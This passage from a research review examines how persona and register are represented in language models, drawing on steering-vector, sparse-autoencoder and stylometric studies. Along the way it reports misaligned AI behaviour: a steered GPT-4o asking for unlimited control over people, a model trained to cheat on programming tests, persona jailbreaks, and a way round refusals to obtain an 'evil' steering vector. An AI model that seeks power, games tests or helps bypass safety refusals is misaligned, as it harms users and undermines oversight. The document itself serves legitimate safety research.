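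The researchers ran GPT-4o on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and calculated how much the average activation of each latent had risen. They then averaged the increases over nine misaligned models, one trained on insecure code and eight on obviously wrong advice. Latents are numbered by the size of this average increase, so latent #10 had the tenth-largest.

A latent's activation could rise as a side effect of fine-tuning, so the researchers tested the top 1,000 latents by steering. They added each one to the original GPT-4o at a fixed strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. For each of these, they found the highest strength at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, and compared the latents at those strengths. Ten stood out, and latent #10 had the strongest effect.

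Adding latent #10 to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned. When the researchers offered the steered model a single wish, its response was a request for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Subtracting the latent from misaligned models reduced their misalignment. Among the models fine-tuned on synthetic code and advice, the increase in the latent's activation also distinguished every misaligned model from every aligned one. When the researchers realigned the insecure-code model by training it on about 120 examples of secure code, the latent's activation fell too.

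Another test helps explain why fine-tuning would strengthen this latent. Adding the latent to the original model made the wrong answers in every bad-advice dataset more probable and the correct answers in almost all the good-advice datasets less probable. This fits the persona selection model, in which training on bad advice favours the sort of character who would give it.

But latent #10 isn't a general measure of misalignment. Some versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on human-written data gave harmful, often barely coherent answers with little increase in the latent's activity. Another version, trained to cheat on programming tests, scored zero on the main misalignment test even though the latent had become more active.

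### Why "toxic persona"?

Wang and colleagues named latent #10 after looking at the texts that activated it most strongly. In WebText, an open collection of web pages, these were mostly quotations from morally questionable characters. One is a transcript of two German servicemen joking about their wartime exploits, including firing at mansions on a mountainside. In a collection of real chats, the strongest examples were offensive passages and jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety training. One was a request for a career counsellor with no regard for ethics or the law.

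Wang and colleagues argue that latent #10 represents a simulated character with consistent traits, rather than a single trait such as cruelty. Their best evidence comes from 15,000 jailbreak prompts, which a judge model sorted by whether they told the target model to adopt a transgressive persona. When a random persona jailbreak is compared with a random ordinary instruction, the latent is more active on the jailbreak 96% of the time. When the comparison is with a random jailbreak that uses another method, the figure is 93%. Harmful intent in the prompt is therefore not enough to explain the latent's activity.

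The evidence from pre-training text is less clear. The texts that activate the latent most strongly also include a news report about a mock award for sexist remarks and an ironic history of Texas. Neither centres on a villain speaking, although the news report quotes offensive remarks. These texts may share an attitude that appears in several kinds of writing. The label is also based on the latent's strongest activations, and weaker activations might occur in quite different texts.

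The other nine latents further complicate the word "persona". Several involve sarcasm, such as sarcastic advice (#89) and sarcasm in fiction (#55). Others have labels that could name registers or genres, including "scathing review" (#269) and "first person narrative" (#573). Wang and colleagues note that many of the ten represent properties that long stretches of a document share and that do not depend on particular words. These latents resemble registers, whose features run through a whole text. The latents also differ in which behaviours they affect. Latent #10 increases recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while the latent for sarcasm and satire (#31) can cause factual errors.

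### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* mapped many personas at once in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers used five system prompts for each of 275 roles and asked 240 questions under each prompt, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A judge model rated whether each answer played the role fully, partly or not at all. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations separately for full and partial role-play, leaving out any group with fewer than ten answers. This produced between 377 and 463 role vectors, depending on the model.

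They subtracted the average of all the role vectors from each one and applied principal component analysis. The first component is the direction *u*, of length 1, along which the projections *v* · *u* of the role vectors vary the most. Each later component is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. The table shows the five roles at each end of the first component and the number of components needed to account for 70% of the variation.

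| Model | Components for 70% | Roles at one end | Roles at the other end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 4 | bohemian, trickster, bard, prophet, romantic | engineer, analyst, researcher, examiner, forecaster |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8 | bohemian, wanderer, trickster, exile, actor | evaluator, examiner, reviewer, analyst, consultant |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19 | ghost, hermit, wraith, leviathan, bard | interpreter, tutor, evaluator, reviewer, consultant |

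The roles line up similarly on this component in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The researchers then had the models answer the same questions without playing a role, and recorded their activations. This default Assistant was almost at one end of the component, next to the consultants and reviewers, although it was not among the roles used to compute it. On the next nine components, the Assistant was much nearer the middle.

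The researchers therefore defined the Assistant Axis directly, as the default Assistant's average activation minus the average for the fully played roles. They compared it with the first component using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors pointing in opposite directions. At the middle layer, the similarity was above 0.71 in every model.

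The remaining components are less consistent across models. In Qwen and Llama, the second component runs from collective beings, such as a hive or swarm, to individuals, such as a teenager. In Gemma, it runs from informal roles, such as bartender and podcaster, to systematic ones, such as theorist and summarizer.

Post-training does not seem to have created the axis from nothing. The researchers gave Gemma's base model the answers written by the chat version and repeated the analysis. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the originals. This shows that the base model represents the differences between those answers in much the same way, but not that it would produce such characters itself. The researchers also tested how the axis affects what base models write, by adding the axis from two chat models to the corresponding base models as they completed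 phrases like "My job is to". The base models wrote more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and less often about a religious purpose.

### Steering away from the Assistant

When a chat model plays a lawyer or a debugger, it often still identifies itself as an AI. The researchers steered the models away from the Assistant in 50 such roles. Before steering, when Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it named its developer, Alibaba. After moderate steering, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Gemma adopted nonhuman identities more often than human ones, while Llama adopted both about equally often.

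Stronger steering also shifted Llama and Gemma to mystical, theatrical prose. Qwen showed some of this too, and as a debugger it wrote, "I'm a coder, and I pray to the god of the code".

So a direction that the researchers computed from roles also affects how the model writes. A register account could explain this by the bards and prophets among the roles far from the Assistant. Such characters speak in elevated language in books, so a push toward the average of these roles would produce it. But strong steering can also move activations outside their normal range, and the result may be exaggerated text that resembles no human register. The study does not settle which explanation is right, because the researchers classified the answers with a judge model and did not count grammatical features.

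Moving away from the Assistant makes harm more likely but isn't harmful in itself. The researchers gave Qwen various roles and then asked harmful questions. The further its first answer lay from the Assistant, the more often it complied, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. But the demon role gave more harmful answers than the angel role, though both are about equally far from the Assistant, so the axis doesn't measure stance. The researchers also tried activation capping, which pushes the activations back whenever their projection on the axis falls below a chosen minimum. In Qwen and Llama, this reduced harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering benchmark performance.

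The kind of conversation also moves a model along the axis. In simulated conversations, all three models stayed near the Assistant during coding and writing tasks but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. A numerical summary of the user's latest message predicted between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis. Requests for checklists and technical explanations kept the model close to the Assistant, while emotional disclosures and requests for a particular literary voice moved it away. Linguists would expect a change of purpose and addressee to change the register too, so these conversations don't show whether the axis tracks persona or register.

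### Principal components and register dimensions

Principal component analysis of roles, like Biber's factor analysis of registers, reduces many varieties to a few scales that researchers have to interpret. The results of both methods depend on the material they start from. Claude Sonnet 4 helped the researchers write the list of 275 roles, and a list without ghosts and prophets might have produced a different first component. But a separate list of 240 traits gave a similar result, with "methodical" and "calm" at one end and "flippant" and "bitter" at the other.

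The data are very different, however. Biber counted features with a known meaning in texts that people had written or spoken for their own purposes. If a text scores high on the first dimension, a reader can find the contractions in it. *The Assistant Axis* uses answers that models wrote under instructions to play a part, and it measures thousands of numbers that mean little individually. Researchers can describe a component only by the roles at its ends or by what happens when they steer the model along it.

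The role analysis also discards more variation than Biber's. Biber derived his factors from individual texts, whereas each role vector is an average over as many as 1,200 answers, which removes the differences between answers in the same role before the analysis begins. This may partly explain why so few components are enough. The researchers subtracted the mean but, unlike Biber, did not divide by the standard deviation, so the most variable activations had the most influence.

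On 18,777 answers to ordinary chat messages, the persona components accounted for between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variation in activations. The researchers think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the answers, though they did not test this. If they are right, much of the grammar that Biber counted lies outside the space of personas, which would be evidence against equating personas with registers. But Gemma's second component suggests some overlap, since its contrast between bartenders and summarizers resembles Biber's contrast between involved and informational texts. Scoring the role-played answers on Biber's dimensions would test this resemblance.

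### The same traits in different models

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) is the largest comparison of persona vectors across traits. It covers 53 traits in two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. It classifies a trait as natural if the model scores at least 70 out of 100 on it without steering and steering adds at most 10 points. A trait is steerable if it starts below 70 and gains at least 10. It is intractable if it starts below 70 and gains less than 10, or if the method yields no usable vector.

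| Traits | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
|---|---|---|
| 17 for clinicians, such as empathy | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| 19 general, such as sarcasm | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4, plus "evil" |
| 8 for primary teachers, such as patience | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| 9 for AI agents, such as resourcefulness | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

The two models are very similar in professional behaviour but differ in general personality. Steering had the most effect on exaggerated or undesirable traits. Hyperbole ranked first in both models, and impoliteness and hallucination were also in the top five for Qwen3-8B. This is partly because a trait that starts at 90 can gain only 10 points. Zeng and colleagues did not compare their vectors with random ones of the same length, so some of the gains may come from disturbing the model in any direction.

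A standard method failed for the trait "evil" because the model gpt-oss-20b refused to write evil answers, leaving none to average. Zeng and colleagues instead extracted the vector from a version of the model that someone had fine-tuned to be amoral, and added it to the original. The evil score rose to an average of 62 in the best setting, with a standard deviation of 44. The original model could therefore respond to the direction, even though its refusals had kept the standard method from finding it.

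Combining persona vectors also had unpredictable results, which shows that their effects are not independent. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B with every pair of the 19 general traits. Both traits appeared in 64 of the 171 pairs, one dominated in 67, and both weakened substantially in 40, all of which combined two steerable traits.

### The influence of judges and lists

All of these methods use language models as judges, often at more than one stage. Moskvoretskii and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4.1-mini both to select the answers for a vector and to score the steered results. If a judge scores rude answers as evil, it will select them for the vector and then count the steered model's rudeness as success. Zeng and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b to score both models, one of which was gpt-oss-20b itself. Comparing judges with people helps somewhat. In *The Assistant Axis*, the harmfulness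 judge agreed with a human on 91.6% of 200 answers.

Persona vectors and role vectors also depend on someone's list of traits or characters. Sparse autoencoders reduce that dependence, but Wang and colleagues already knew what misbehaviour to look for and had questions that elicited it. When they ranked the latents using only the fine-tuning data, latent #10 came 58th, and the three main sarcasm latents came 45th, 47th and 73rd. A researcher reading down that list would have reached them eventually, but would still have needed a way to tell which latents caused harm.

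### More than one vector for the same trait

Even a vector that steers perfectly may not be the only one that does. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) give a mathematical argument for this in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. For a small push of strength *α*, the change in the model's output is approximately:

change in output ≈ *α* · *J* · *v*

The matrix *J* describes how the score of each possible next token changes with each number in the activations. Suppose *J* · *v*₀ = 0 for some nonzero vector *v*₀. Then *J* · (*v* + *v*₀) = *J* · *v*, so *v* and *v* + *v*₀ have the same effect on the output even though they point in different directions. The same is true if *v*₀ is replaced by any multiple of it, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect as *v*.

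The algebra is correct, but it doesn't establish whether real models have directions with no effect. *J* also changes from prompt to prompt, so a direction that does nothing in one context may have an effect in another. Venkatesh and Kurapath therefore ran experiments on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five traits, including formality and politeness. They added random vectors at right angles to the steering vector, and the trait scores barely changed.

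Their more sensitive test supports the claim less. When the added vector was as long as the steering vector, it changed the next-token scores by 54% to 105% as much as steering did. The outputs therefore differed, although they may have been equally formal or polite. In another test, two sentiment vectors in Llama had a cosine similarity of −0.54 but similar effects on the trait score. If the components at right angles did nothing, vectors pointing in largely opposite directions should have had opposite effects. Perhaps neither vector changed the sentiment much.

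There is still good evidence for a weaker conclusion, that quite different vectors can produce the same trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that "evil" vectors from very early in pre-training could steer the finished chat model, although the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pre-training. A persona vector and a direction for some register could therefore be nearly at right angles and still have similar effects on what the model writes, so researchers would have to compare the resulting texts as well as the angles.

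## Do models track register?

Language models represent register internally, and researchers can make a model write more or less formally by changing its activations. Models also vary their grammar with the kind of text they are writing, but less than people do. Chat models in particular drift toward dense, noun-heavy prose that resembles encyclopedia writing but doesn't quite match any human register linguists have compared it with.

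The proposal that personas are registers can be true only if models track register. That alone is not enough to establish it, because a model could represent register and persona separately.

### Predicting the kind of text from activations

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input and predicts a property of the text. In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict what kind of text the open model Mistral-7B was processing.

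They used two collections. For the first, they had the chat version of Mistral-7B respond to 669 prompts. GPT-4 Turbo then divided the responses into passages and labelled each as instructional, explanatory, speech, narrative or code. After people reviewed the labels, the collection had about 3,200 passages. The second was CORE, the web pages labelled by register, with its many registers merged into eight, including news reports, opinion, personal blogs and discussion.

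For every text, the researchers averaged each layer's activations over the tokens. They trained several standard classifiers on 80% of the texts and tested them on the rest. They scored the classifiers by macro F1, the unweighted average of each category's F1 score, so the 214 instructional web pages counted as much as the 6,992 news reports. The best classifiers reached 0.98 on the generated passages and 0.71 on the web pages. Later layers did better than earlier ones.

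A probe could classify some passages correctly even if the network's parameters were random. Such a network still turns different words into different activations, so the probe could learn that passages containing "def" and "return" are code. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on a copy of Mistral-7B with random parameters. The probes did worse on that copy with both collections, so training must have made the categories easier to read from the activations.

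The researchers go too far in taking this as proof that the probes don't rely on spurious correlations, because training also teaches a model about subject matter. One of the eight web categories is sports reports, which a probe could separate from other news by topic alone. Ruling this out would require comparing, for example, news reports and opinion pieces about the same events.

The gap between 0.98 and 0.71 is also hard to interpret. The generated categories are easy to tell apart, since code looks nothing like a story, but people often disagree about the register of a web page, so some of the probes' apparent errors may be errors in the labels. Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present in the activations. Researchers have to steer the model to find out whether it uses that information.

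### Slang in nine languages

In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) studied informal language in the chat model Gemma-2-9B-IT. They collected 8,621 sentences in English, Hebrew and Russian, built around words with both a literal and a slang sense. For example, "fire" is literal in a sentence about a fire in London and slang in "That movie was straight fire." The word is the same in both, so a feature that distinguishes them must depend on context.

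A sparse autoencoder broke the activations on these words into 131,072 features. For each feature, the researchers calculated how much more often it was active on slang:

Δ = P(active | slang) − P(active | literal)

A feature that was active on 30% of slang uses and 10% of literal uses would have a Δ of 0.2. The researchers listed the 100 features with the highest Δ in each language. At layer 20, ten features were on all three lists, 30 were on two and 210 were on only one. The overlap is small but larger than chance would explain, since when the researchers shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, the three lists shared 0.74 features on average and never more than seven. About half of the shared features also make informal words such as "dudes", "vibes" and "dope" more likely, and the rest show no clear pattern.

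Kialy and colleagues averaged the directions of the ten shared features. They steered the model by adding or subtracting this average while it completed 20 openings, such as "I think that...", in nine languages. They had not used six of these languages (German, Japanese, Hindi, Thai, Georgian and Amharic) to find the features. GPT-4o-mini rated the formality of each completion from 0 to 1.

In all nine languages, the text became less formal as the researchers moved from subtracting the direction to adding it. The correlations ranged from −0.33 in Georgian to −0.51 in Japanese. Average formality in the six new languages fell from 0.55 at the most formal setting to 0.25 at the most informal. Random features did not have this effect. Given the opening "Yo, that party was...", the model continued "a lot of fun. I met some interesting people" under formal steering and "LIT last night!" under informal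 steering.

This is good evidence that a partly shared representation controls how casually the model writes. The exact figures are less certain because GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated only 0.62 with human ratings, and people checked just four of the languages. About a tenth of the completions also switched to another language, usually English.

It is harder to say what the ten features represent. Slang is only one part of informal register, which also includes grammatical choices such as using contractions and omitting "that". The slang in the published English examples is also praise ("they look sick!"), so some features might be responding to enthusiasm. Kialy and colleagues accept that the slang and literal uses can differ in emotion and stance, but argue that register cannot, even in principle, be completely separated from these, because speakers create it partly through such choices.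 If they are right, there may be no pure register feature to compare with a persona feature.

### Attention heads that carry personas

*Steering at the Source* traces persona vectors to particular parts of a model. Each layer contains several attention heads, small components that copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. The researchers computed a separate persona vector for each head's output and measured how much each vector contributed to the one for all the layer's heads combined. They did this for evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion and a chronic helplessness that they call "loser".

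In Qwen2.5-7B, the same three heads in layer 20 contributed strongly to all of these traits. In Llama-3.1-8B, three heads in layer 14 did. The researchers then used system prompts to ask Qwen for a trait and switched off the most important heads in layers 20, 15 and 19. The trait scores dropped sharply, but the answers stayed coherent and the model scored about the same as before on a test of general knowledge. Switching off random heads had no such effect on the traits.

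The researchers named these components Style Modulation Heads, but by "style" they mean how a persona comes across rather than an author's preferences. The traits pass through the same heads, but each still has its own vector. The heads might also be passing on the system prompt's description of the persona. They don't seem to pass on instructions in general, because the model's score on an instruction-following test held up when the researchers switched off the heads in layers 20 and 15. Nobody has reported whether the same heads respond to ordinary registers, such as those of a news report and a conversation. If they did, that would be evidence that models use the same components for persona and register.

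Steering only these heads gave the best balance between trait and coherence in 20 of 24 comparisons. In Llama, the exceptions were steering toward evil, sycophancy and hallucination. For harmful traits, steering at other points also sometimes did less damage to the model's general abilities. The researchers conclude that harmful responses are "not just stylistic artifacts". The result with three heads may also be specific to small models, since in Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B the relevant heads were spread over several layers.

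### Ways of writing that steer well or badly

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, applied the persona vector method to 36 ways of writing in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each one, they chose the layer and strength that produced the most of the trait while keeping the text coherent. Some ways of writing ranked near the top or the bottom in both models:

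| Among the ten best in both models | Among the ten worst in both models |
|---|---|
| Formal tone | Screenplay |
| Informal tone | Tweet style |
| Step-by-step structure | Question-and-answer style |
| Bullet points | Rhyme |
| Rhetorical questions | Third-person perspective |
| Words in capitals for emphasis | Conditional expressions |

The distinction between registers and genres doesn't fully explain which traits steer well. Steering adds the same vector at every token, which suits formality, a trait that runs through the whole text. A screenplay needs scene headings and characters' names in particular places. But bullet points also depend on layout, and they steered well. Third-person pronouns and conditionals, which are among the grammatical features Biber counted, steered badly. Subbiah and colleagues suggest another factor, which is that the successful traits resemble what these models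 tend to write anyway.

The tasks also affected the results. The researchers tuned the vectors on short questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee, which people rarely answer with a screenplay. When they applied the vectors to summaries and emails, tweet style became much stronger, while headings and second-person narrative became weaker. Different judges scored the two settings, so some of the change may come from the scoring. Poor steering doesn't show that a model lacks a register, since the researchers extracted the screenplay vector from screenplays that the same model had written on request.

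### Continuing a human text

*Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024) tests how well models write in different registers. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues collected 12,000 English texts, from podcast transcripts to academic articles, and cut two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. They gave the first passage to six models, asked for 500 more words in the same style, and compared the results with the second human passage using Biber's features.

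The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and two sizes of Llama 3, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. Instruction tuning is the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. The models date from 2024, so the exact rates are out of date, but the comparison between the two versions of Llama is still informative.

The base versions of Llama used most features about as often as people did. All the instruction-tuned models favoured constructions typical of dense, informational prose, even when continuing informal speech. The table shows GPT-4o's rates for five features.

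| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate relative to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "*Leaning on the door*, she waited" | 5.3 times |
| "That" clause as subject | "*That nobody came* was typical" | 2.6 times |
| Nominalisation | "development" | 2.1 times |
| Phrasal coordination | "heat *and* water" | 1.9 times |
| Passive without an agent | "The boiler was mended" | About half |

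The larger models were no closer to human writing than the smaller ones. A classifier that used only these features identified which of seven sources (the human authors and six models) had written a passage 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Most of its errors confused two sizes of the same model, and it misclassified only 4.2% of the models' passages as human. Each family of models therefore has recognisable grammatical patterns across many kinds of text.

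Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, used a similar design with 16 models and scored the texts on Biber's six dimensions. People don't keep their own scores constant either. In the human texts, the second half averaged 1.5 points lower than the first on the dimension that runs from involved to informational writing. The benchmark allows for this by dividing:

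*b* = (average gap between human and model continuations) / (standard error of the gap between the halves of the human texts)

A standard error shrinks as the number of texts grows, so *b* is useful for ranking models but doesn't show whether a reader would notice the difference.

In English, the base version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, came closest to the human continuations. Its overall shift was about as large as the shift between the two halves of the human texts. Another base model, OpenAI's old davinci-002, also did well. Most models shifted toward informational writing and explicit reference, and away from abstract style. They matched the human texts much better on the narrative dimension. The models did far worse in Czech, where the best of them, Claude 3 Opus, was about as far from the human texts as the worst models were in English.

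### What the ChatGPT prompt changed

Milička and colleagues also tested how a persona affects register. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo continue the same English texts with a short instruction and with the long system prompt that ChatGPT used in November 2023, which begins by telling the model that it is ChatGPT. The long prompt shifted the dimension scores considerably, and by similar amounts in different kinds of text. It made GPT-3.5 Turbo's writing more similar to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to its own writing with the short instruction.

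This is what one would expect if the Assistant persona brought a register with it. However, the ChatGPT prompt doesn't include an instruction to continue a text, so the researchers had to add one after each passage. The two conditions therefore differed in layout as well as persona. A cleaner test would change only the description of the character.

### Writing from a description of the situation

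When a model continues a human text, the opening already shows the grammar it has to produce. This favours base models, which learned to continue text. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (May 2026) instead describes a situation, and the model has to work out the register. One prompt tells the model that it is taking part in a creative writing forum and should begin a story on a given idea.

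The study covers seven instruction-tuned models from the Apertus, Llama, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Each model wrote 600 texts in each of five registers: conversation, introductions to research papers, wikiHow instructions, amateur fiction and BBC news. The researchers counted Biber's 67 features in every text and compared the models' texts with human ones using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

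MMD starts from the similarity between two texts, which is 1 if their standardised feature counts are identical and approaches 0 as they diverge. The squared distance between the two collections is then:

MMD² = (average similarity among human texts) + (average similarity among model texts) − 2 × (average similarity between human and model texts)

If the three averages were 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5, MMD² would be 0.6 + 0.7 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the model's texts were distributed exactly like the human ones, all three averages would be the same and the distance would be 0. A model can match the human average on every feature and still get a positive distance because its texts are too much alike.

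Two samples of human texts also differ slightly by chance, but their MMD² rarely exceeded about 0.0025. All seven models were further than this from the human texts in all five registers. Relative to that baseline, the models were much further from the human texts in conversation than in wikiHow instructions. The Qwen models were closest to the human texts in conversation, fiction and news, while Apertus 70B was closest in research papers and instructions. Including up to three human examples in the prompt usually helped only a little.

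In conversation, every model wrote less involved text than people do. The models also used more nouns (excluding nominalisations) than people do in conversation, fiction and instructions, where people use relatively few, but fewer than people do in research papers. The models' noun use therefore differs less between registers than people's does, a pattern that an overall average could easily hide.

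### No exact human counterpart

The Assistant's prose clearly belongs toward the informational end of Biber's first dimension, and an older experiment suggests that it is close to encyclopedia writing in particular. In *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared 50 student essays and 50 Wikipedia entries with GPT-3.5's attempts at both on the same topics. A new factor analysis produced three dimensions, the first of which separated the students' essays from the Wikipedia entries. On that dimension, GPT-3.5's essays and encyclopedia entries were both close to the human Wikipedia entries.

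The second dimension separated all of GPT-3.5's texts from all the human ones. GPT-3.5 used many nominalisations and phrases joined by "and", but few adverbs or passives. According to Dentella and colleagues, earlier register studies had not regularly found this pattern. Academic prose also uses many nominalisations, but it uses many passives too. GPT-4o's texts had a similar combination to GPT-3.5's.

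The vocabulary doesn't fit academic prose either. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" and "tapestry" more than 150 times as often as people did, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its passages. Reinhart and colleagues point out that such words would be unremarkable in fiction but are conspicuous in an academic article. It would be hard to name a human register that combines academic nouns, few passives and the vocabulary of a sentimental novel. But Dentella and colleagues compared only two human registers, so another, such as travel brochures or press releases, may be a closer match.

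The density also persists in conversation. *Evaluating chatbot authenticity*, a study of chatbots for testing language learners, found that the chatbots' output had more content words than human speech and relatively few markers of stance. For *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026), Clark, Martin and Mahowald had a language model play a casual user who makes typos and drifts off topic, and collected 1,428 replies from chat models. According to *LLM style*, Reinhart's annotated bibliography, most of the models used stacked nouns and other hard-to-process constructions more often than people do in conversation.

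Clark and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 with a penalty for length, and it began to prefer some of these denser constructions. If training that rewards short answers produces dense grammar, some of what looks like an encyclopedic register in the Assistant's prose may have come from post-training rather than from encyclopedias.

Chat models show the same habits when they continue a novel or a television script as when they answer questions. Because the habits persist when the situation changes, they are a matter of style rather than register in Biber and Conrad's terms. A defender of the register account could say that answering strangers' questions about anything is a new situation and has produced a new register. That would explain why no older register matches, but not why the habits carry over to novels and scripts.

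### How far does instruction tuning narrow the range?

*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* found that the models' texts generally varied less than human texts in four of the five registers, although Apertus 70B and Llama 3.1 8B matched the human variety in research papers. In the fifth register, conversation, the models' texts varied more. The study had no base models for comparison, so it can't show that instruction tuning caused the lower variety.

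The better evidence on the cause comes from models that exist in both base and tuned versions. In Reinhart and colleagues' data, the tuned versions of Llama 3 were further from human writing than the base versions. Milička and colleagues found that the tuned version of Llama 3.1 failed completely on some texts, which had nearly identical scores on the first and fourth dimensions. They also compared GPT-3.5 Turbo's chat mode with its completion mode, which had also undergone some post-training. On the first two dimensions, the modes differed mostly in fiction and hardly at all in news and academic writing.

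*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) reports no statistically significant increase in stylistic divergence after tuning in four pairs of models. But the average divergence rose in three of the four pairs, and in OLMo-1B it rose from 8 to 105. Because the results vary so much, the lack of significance is weak evidence that tuning has no effect.

The loss of range also seems at least partly reversible. *LLM style* describes a 2025 experiment in which Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko measured Biber's features in tweets by people and by language models. The tweets differed systematically at first, but the differences became much smaller after the researchers fine-tuned the models on human tweets.

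## Which training documents do persona features come from?

If personas come from kinds of text, a model should have persona features before developers train it on any Assistant dialogues. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested this by looking for persona vectors at different points in pre-training. A later study ranked a million web pages by how strongly they activate features that make models harmful.

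### How early persona vectors appear

OLMo-3 7B was pre-trained on about 6.1 trillion tokens. Moskvoretskii and colleagues chose 17 of the copies saved during pre-training, most of them from early on, when they expected the fastest changes. From each copy they tried to extract vectors for four traits: evil, impoliteness, humour and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). They then steered each copy with its own vector for a trait and measured how many points this added to the trait score.

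The method needs text that is coherent and shows the trait. After 4.2 billion tokens, the model couldn't write coherently enough for any of the four traits. After 8.4 billion, it could coherently continue the description of a malicious character, but the character did nothing malicious. The first vectors appeared after 12.6 billion tokens, within the first 0.22% of pre-training. They may have existed earlier, since a model could represent malice before it can write about it.

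| Trait | First vector, in tokens read | Points added then | Points added at the end of pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impolite | 12.6 billion | +16.9 | +38.1 |
| Sycophantic | 12.6 billion | +12.1 | +16.2 |
| Evil | 12.6 billion | +9.7 | +16.5 |
| Humorous | 21 billion | +1.2 (not significant) | +5.3 |

Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, and neither did vectors computed after shuffling the answer labels. The real vectors had effects three to ten times larger.

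Humour clearly came last. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that traits appear earlier when they are simpler and more common in the training text. In their view, malice is shallow and ubiquitous online, while humour takes more understanding of context. This is a guess, because they did not count examples of either in the data. They also steered toward humour less strongly than toward the other traits, which could explain part of its smaller effect. The order of the other three is unclear because the effects varied a lot between checkpoints. Sycophancy, for instance, fell from +42.5 after 415 billion tokens to +13.6 after three trillion.

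The results were similar in Apertus-8B, an open model with different training data. Its earliest available checkpoint had been trained on 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of the total. Vectors for evil and impoliteness worked in that checkpoint, and the sycophancy vector first had a statistically significant effect at 630 billion tokens. The replication supports the claim that persona vectors start working early in training, but it can't confirm a figure as low as 0.22%.

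The vectors continued to change after they appeared. A judge model sorted the evil texts using a psychologist's list of four motives. Harm as a means to an end was common throughout training, while harm for pleasure became more frequent over time in both OLMo-3 and Apertus. The evil character therefore changed somewhat during training.

Timing is weak evidence of which documents produced the vectors. If one token in a thousand came from villains' speeches, for example, the model would have trained on nearly 13 million tokens of them by the time the first vectors appeared. The vectors' early appearance rules out post-training as their origin and makes a very rare source unlikely.

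### From the base model to the Assistant

Moskvoretskii and colleagues report that vectors from very early in pre-training still steer the finished chat model, though the early effects are negligible for some traits. The first evil vector raised the chat model's score by 0.09 points out of 100, which is statistically significant but too small for a reader to notice. The vector from the end of pre-training added 11.3. For sycophancy, the first vector added 4.7 points and the last added 7.1. The impoliteness vectors had no significant effect until the model had read about three trillion tokens, roughly half the total. These results better support the conclusion that pre-training had produced usable directions by its end, and that the chat model still responds to them.

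OLMo-3's post-training had three stages: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers; direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers; and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. When the researchers extracted new vectors after the first stage, those for evil, sycophancy and humour were more effective than at the end of pre-training. But the effect of the impoliteness vector fell from +38.1 to +2.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

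Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute this to the polite register of the example answers, which directly contradicts an impolite persona. It doesn't contradict an evil persona in the same way, since a polite answer can still be malicious. If they are right, the register of the training data suppressed one persona but not the others, as a register account would predict. But the base model's impoliteness vector still added 20 points when the researchers applied it to the same fine-tuned model, so the direction was still there, and only the vector extracted from the fine-tuned model's own answers had stopped working. Similarly, gpt-oss-20b's refusals to write evil answers hid a direction that could still steer the model.

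DPO roughly halved the effects of the base model's vectors for evil and impoliteness. The researchers infer that most of the suppression of harmful personas happens at this stage. However, *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* reports that OLMo-3 became less safe after DPO, based on tests of the values it expresses in its answers. Both findings can be true, because a model that is harder to steer toward evil isn't necessarily safer without steering.

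### Features that make four models harmful

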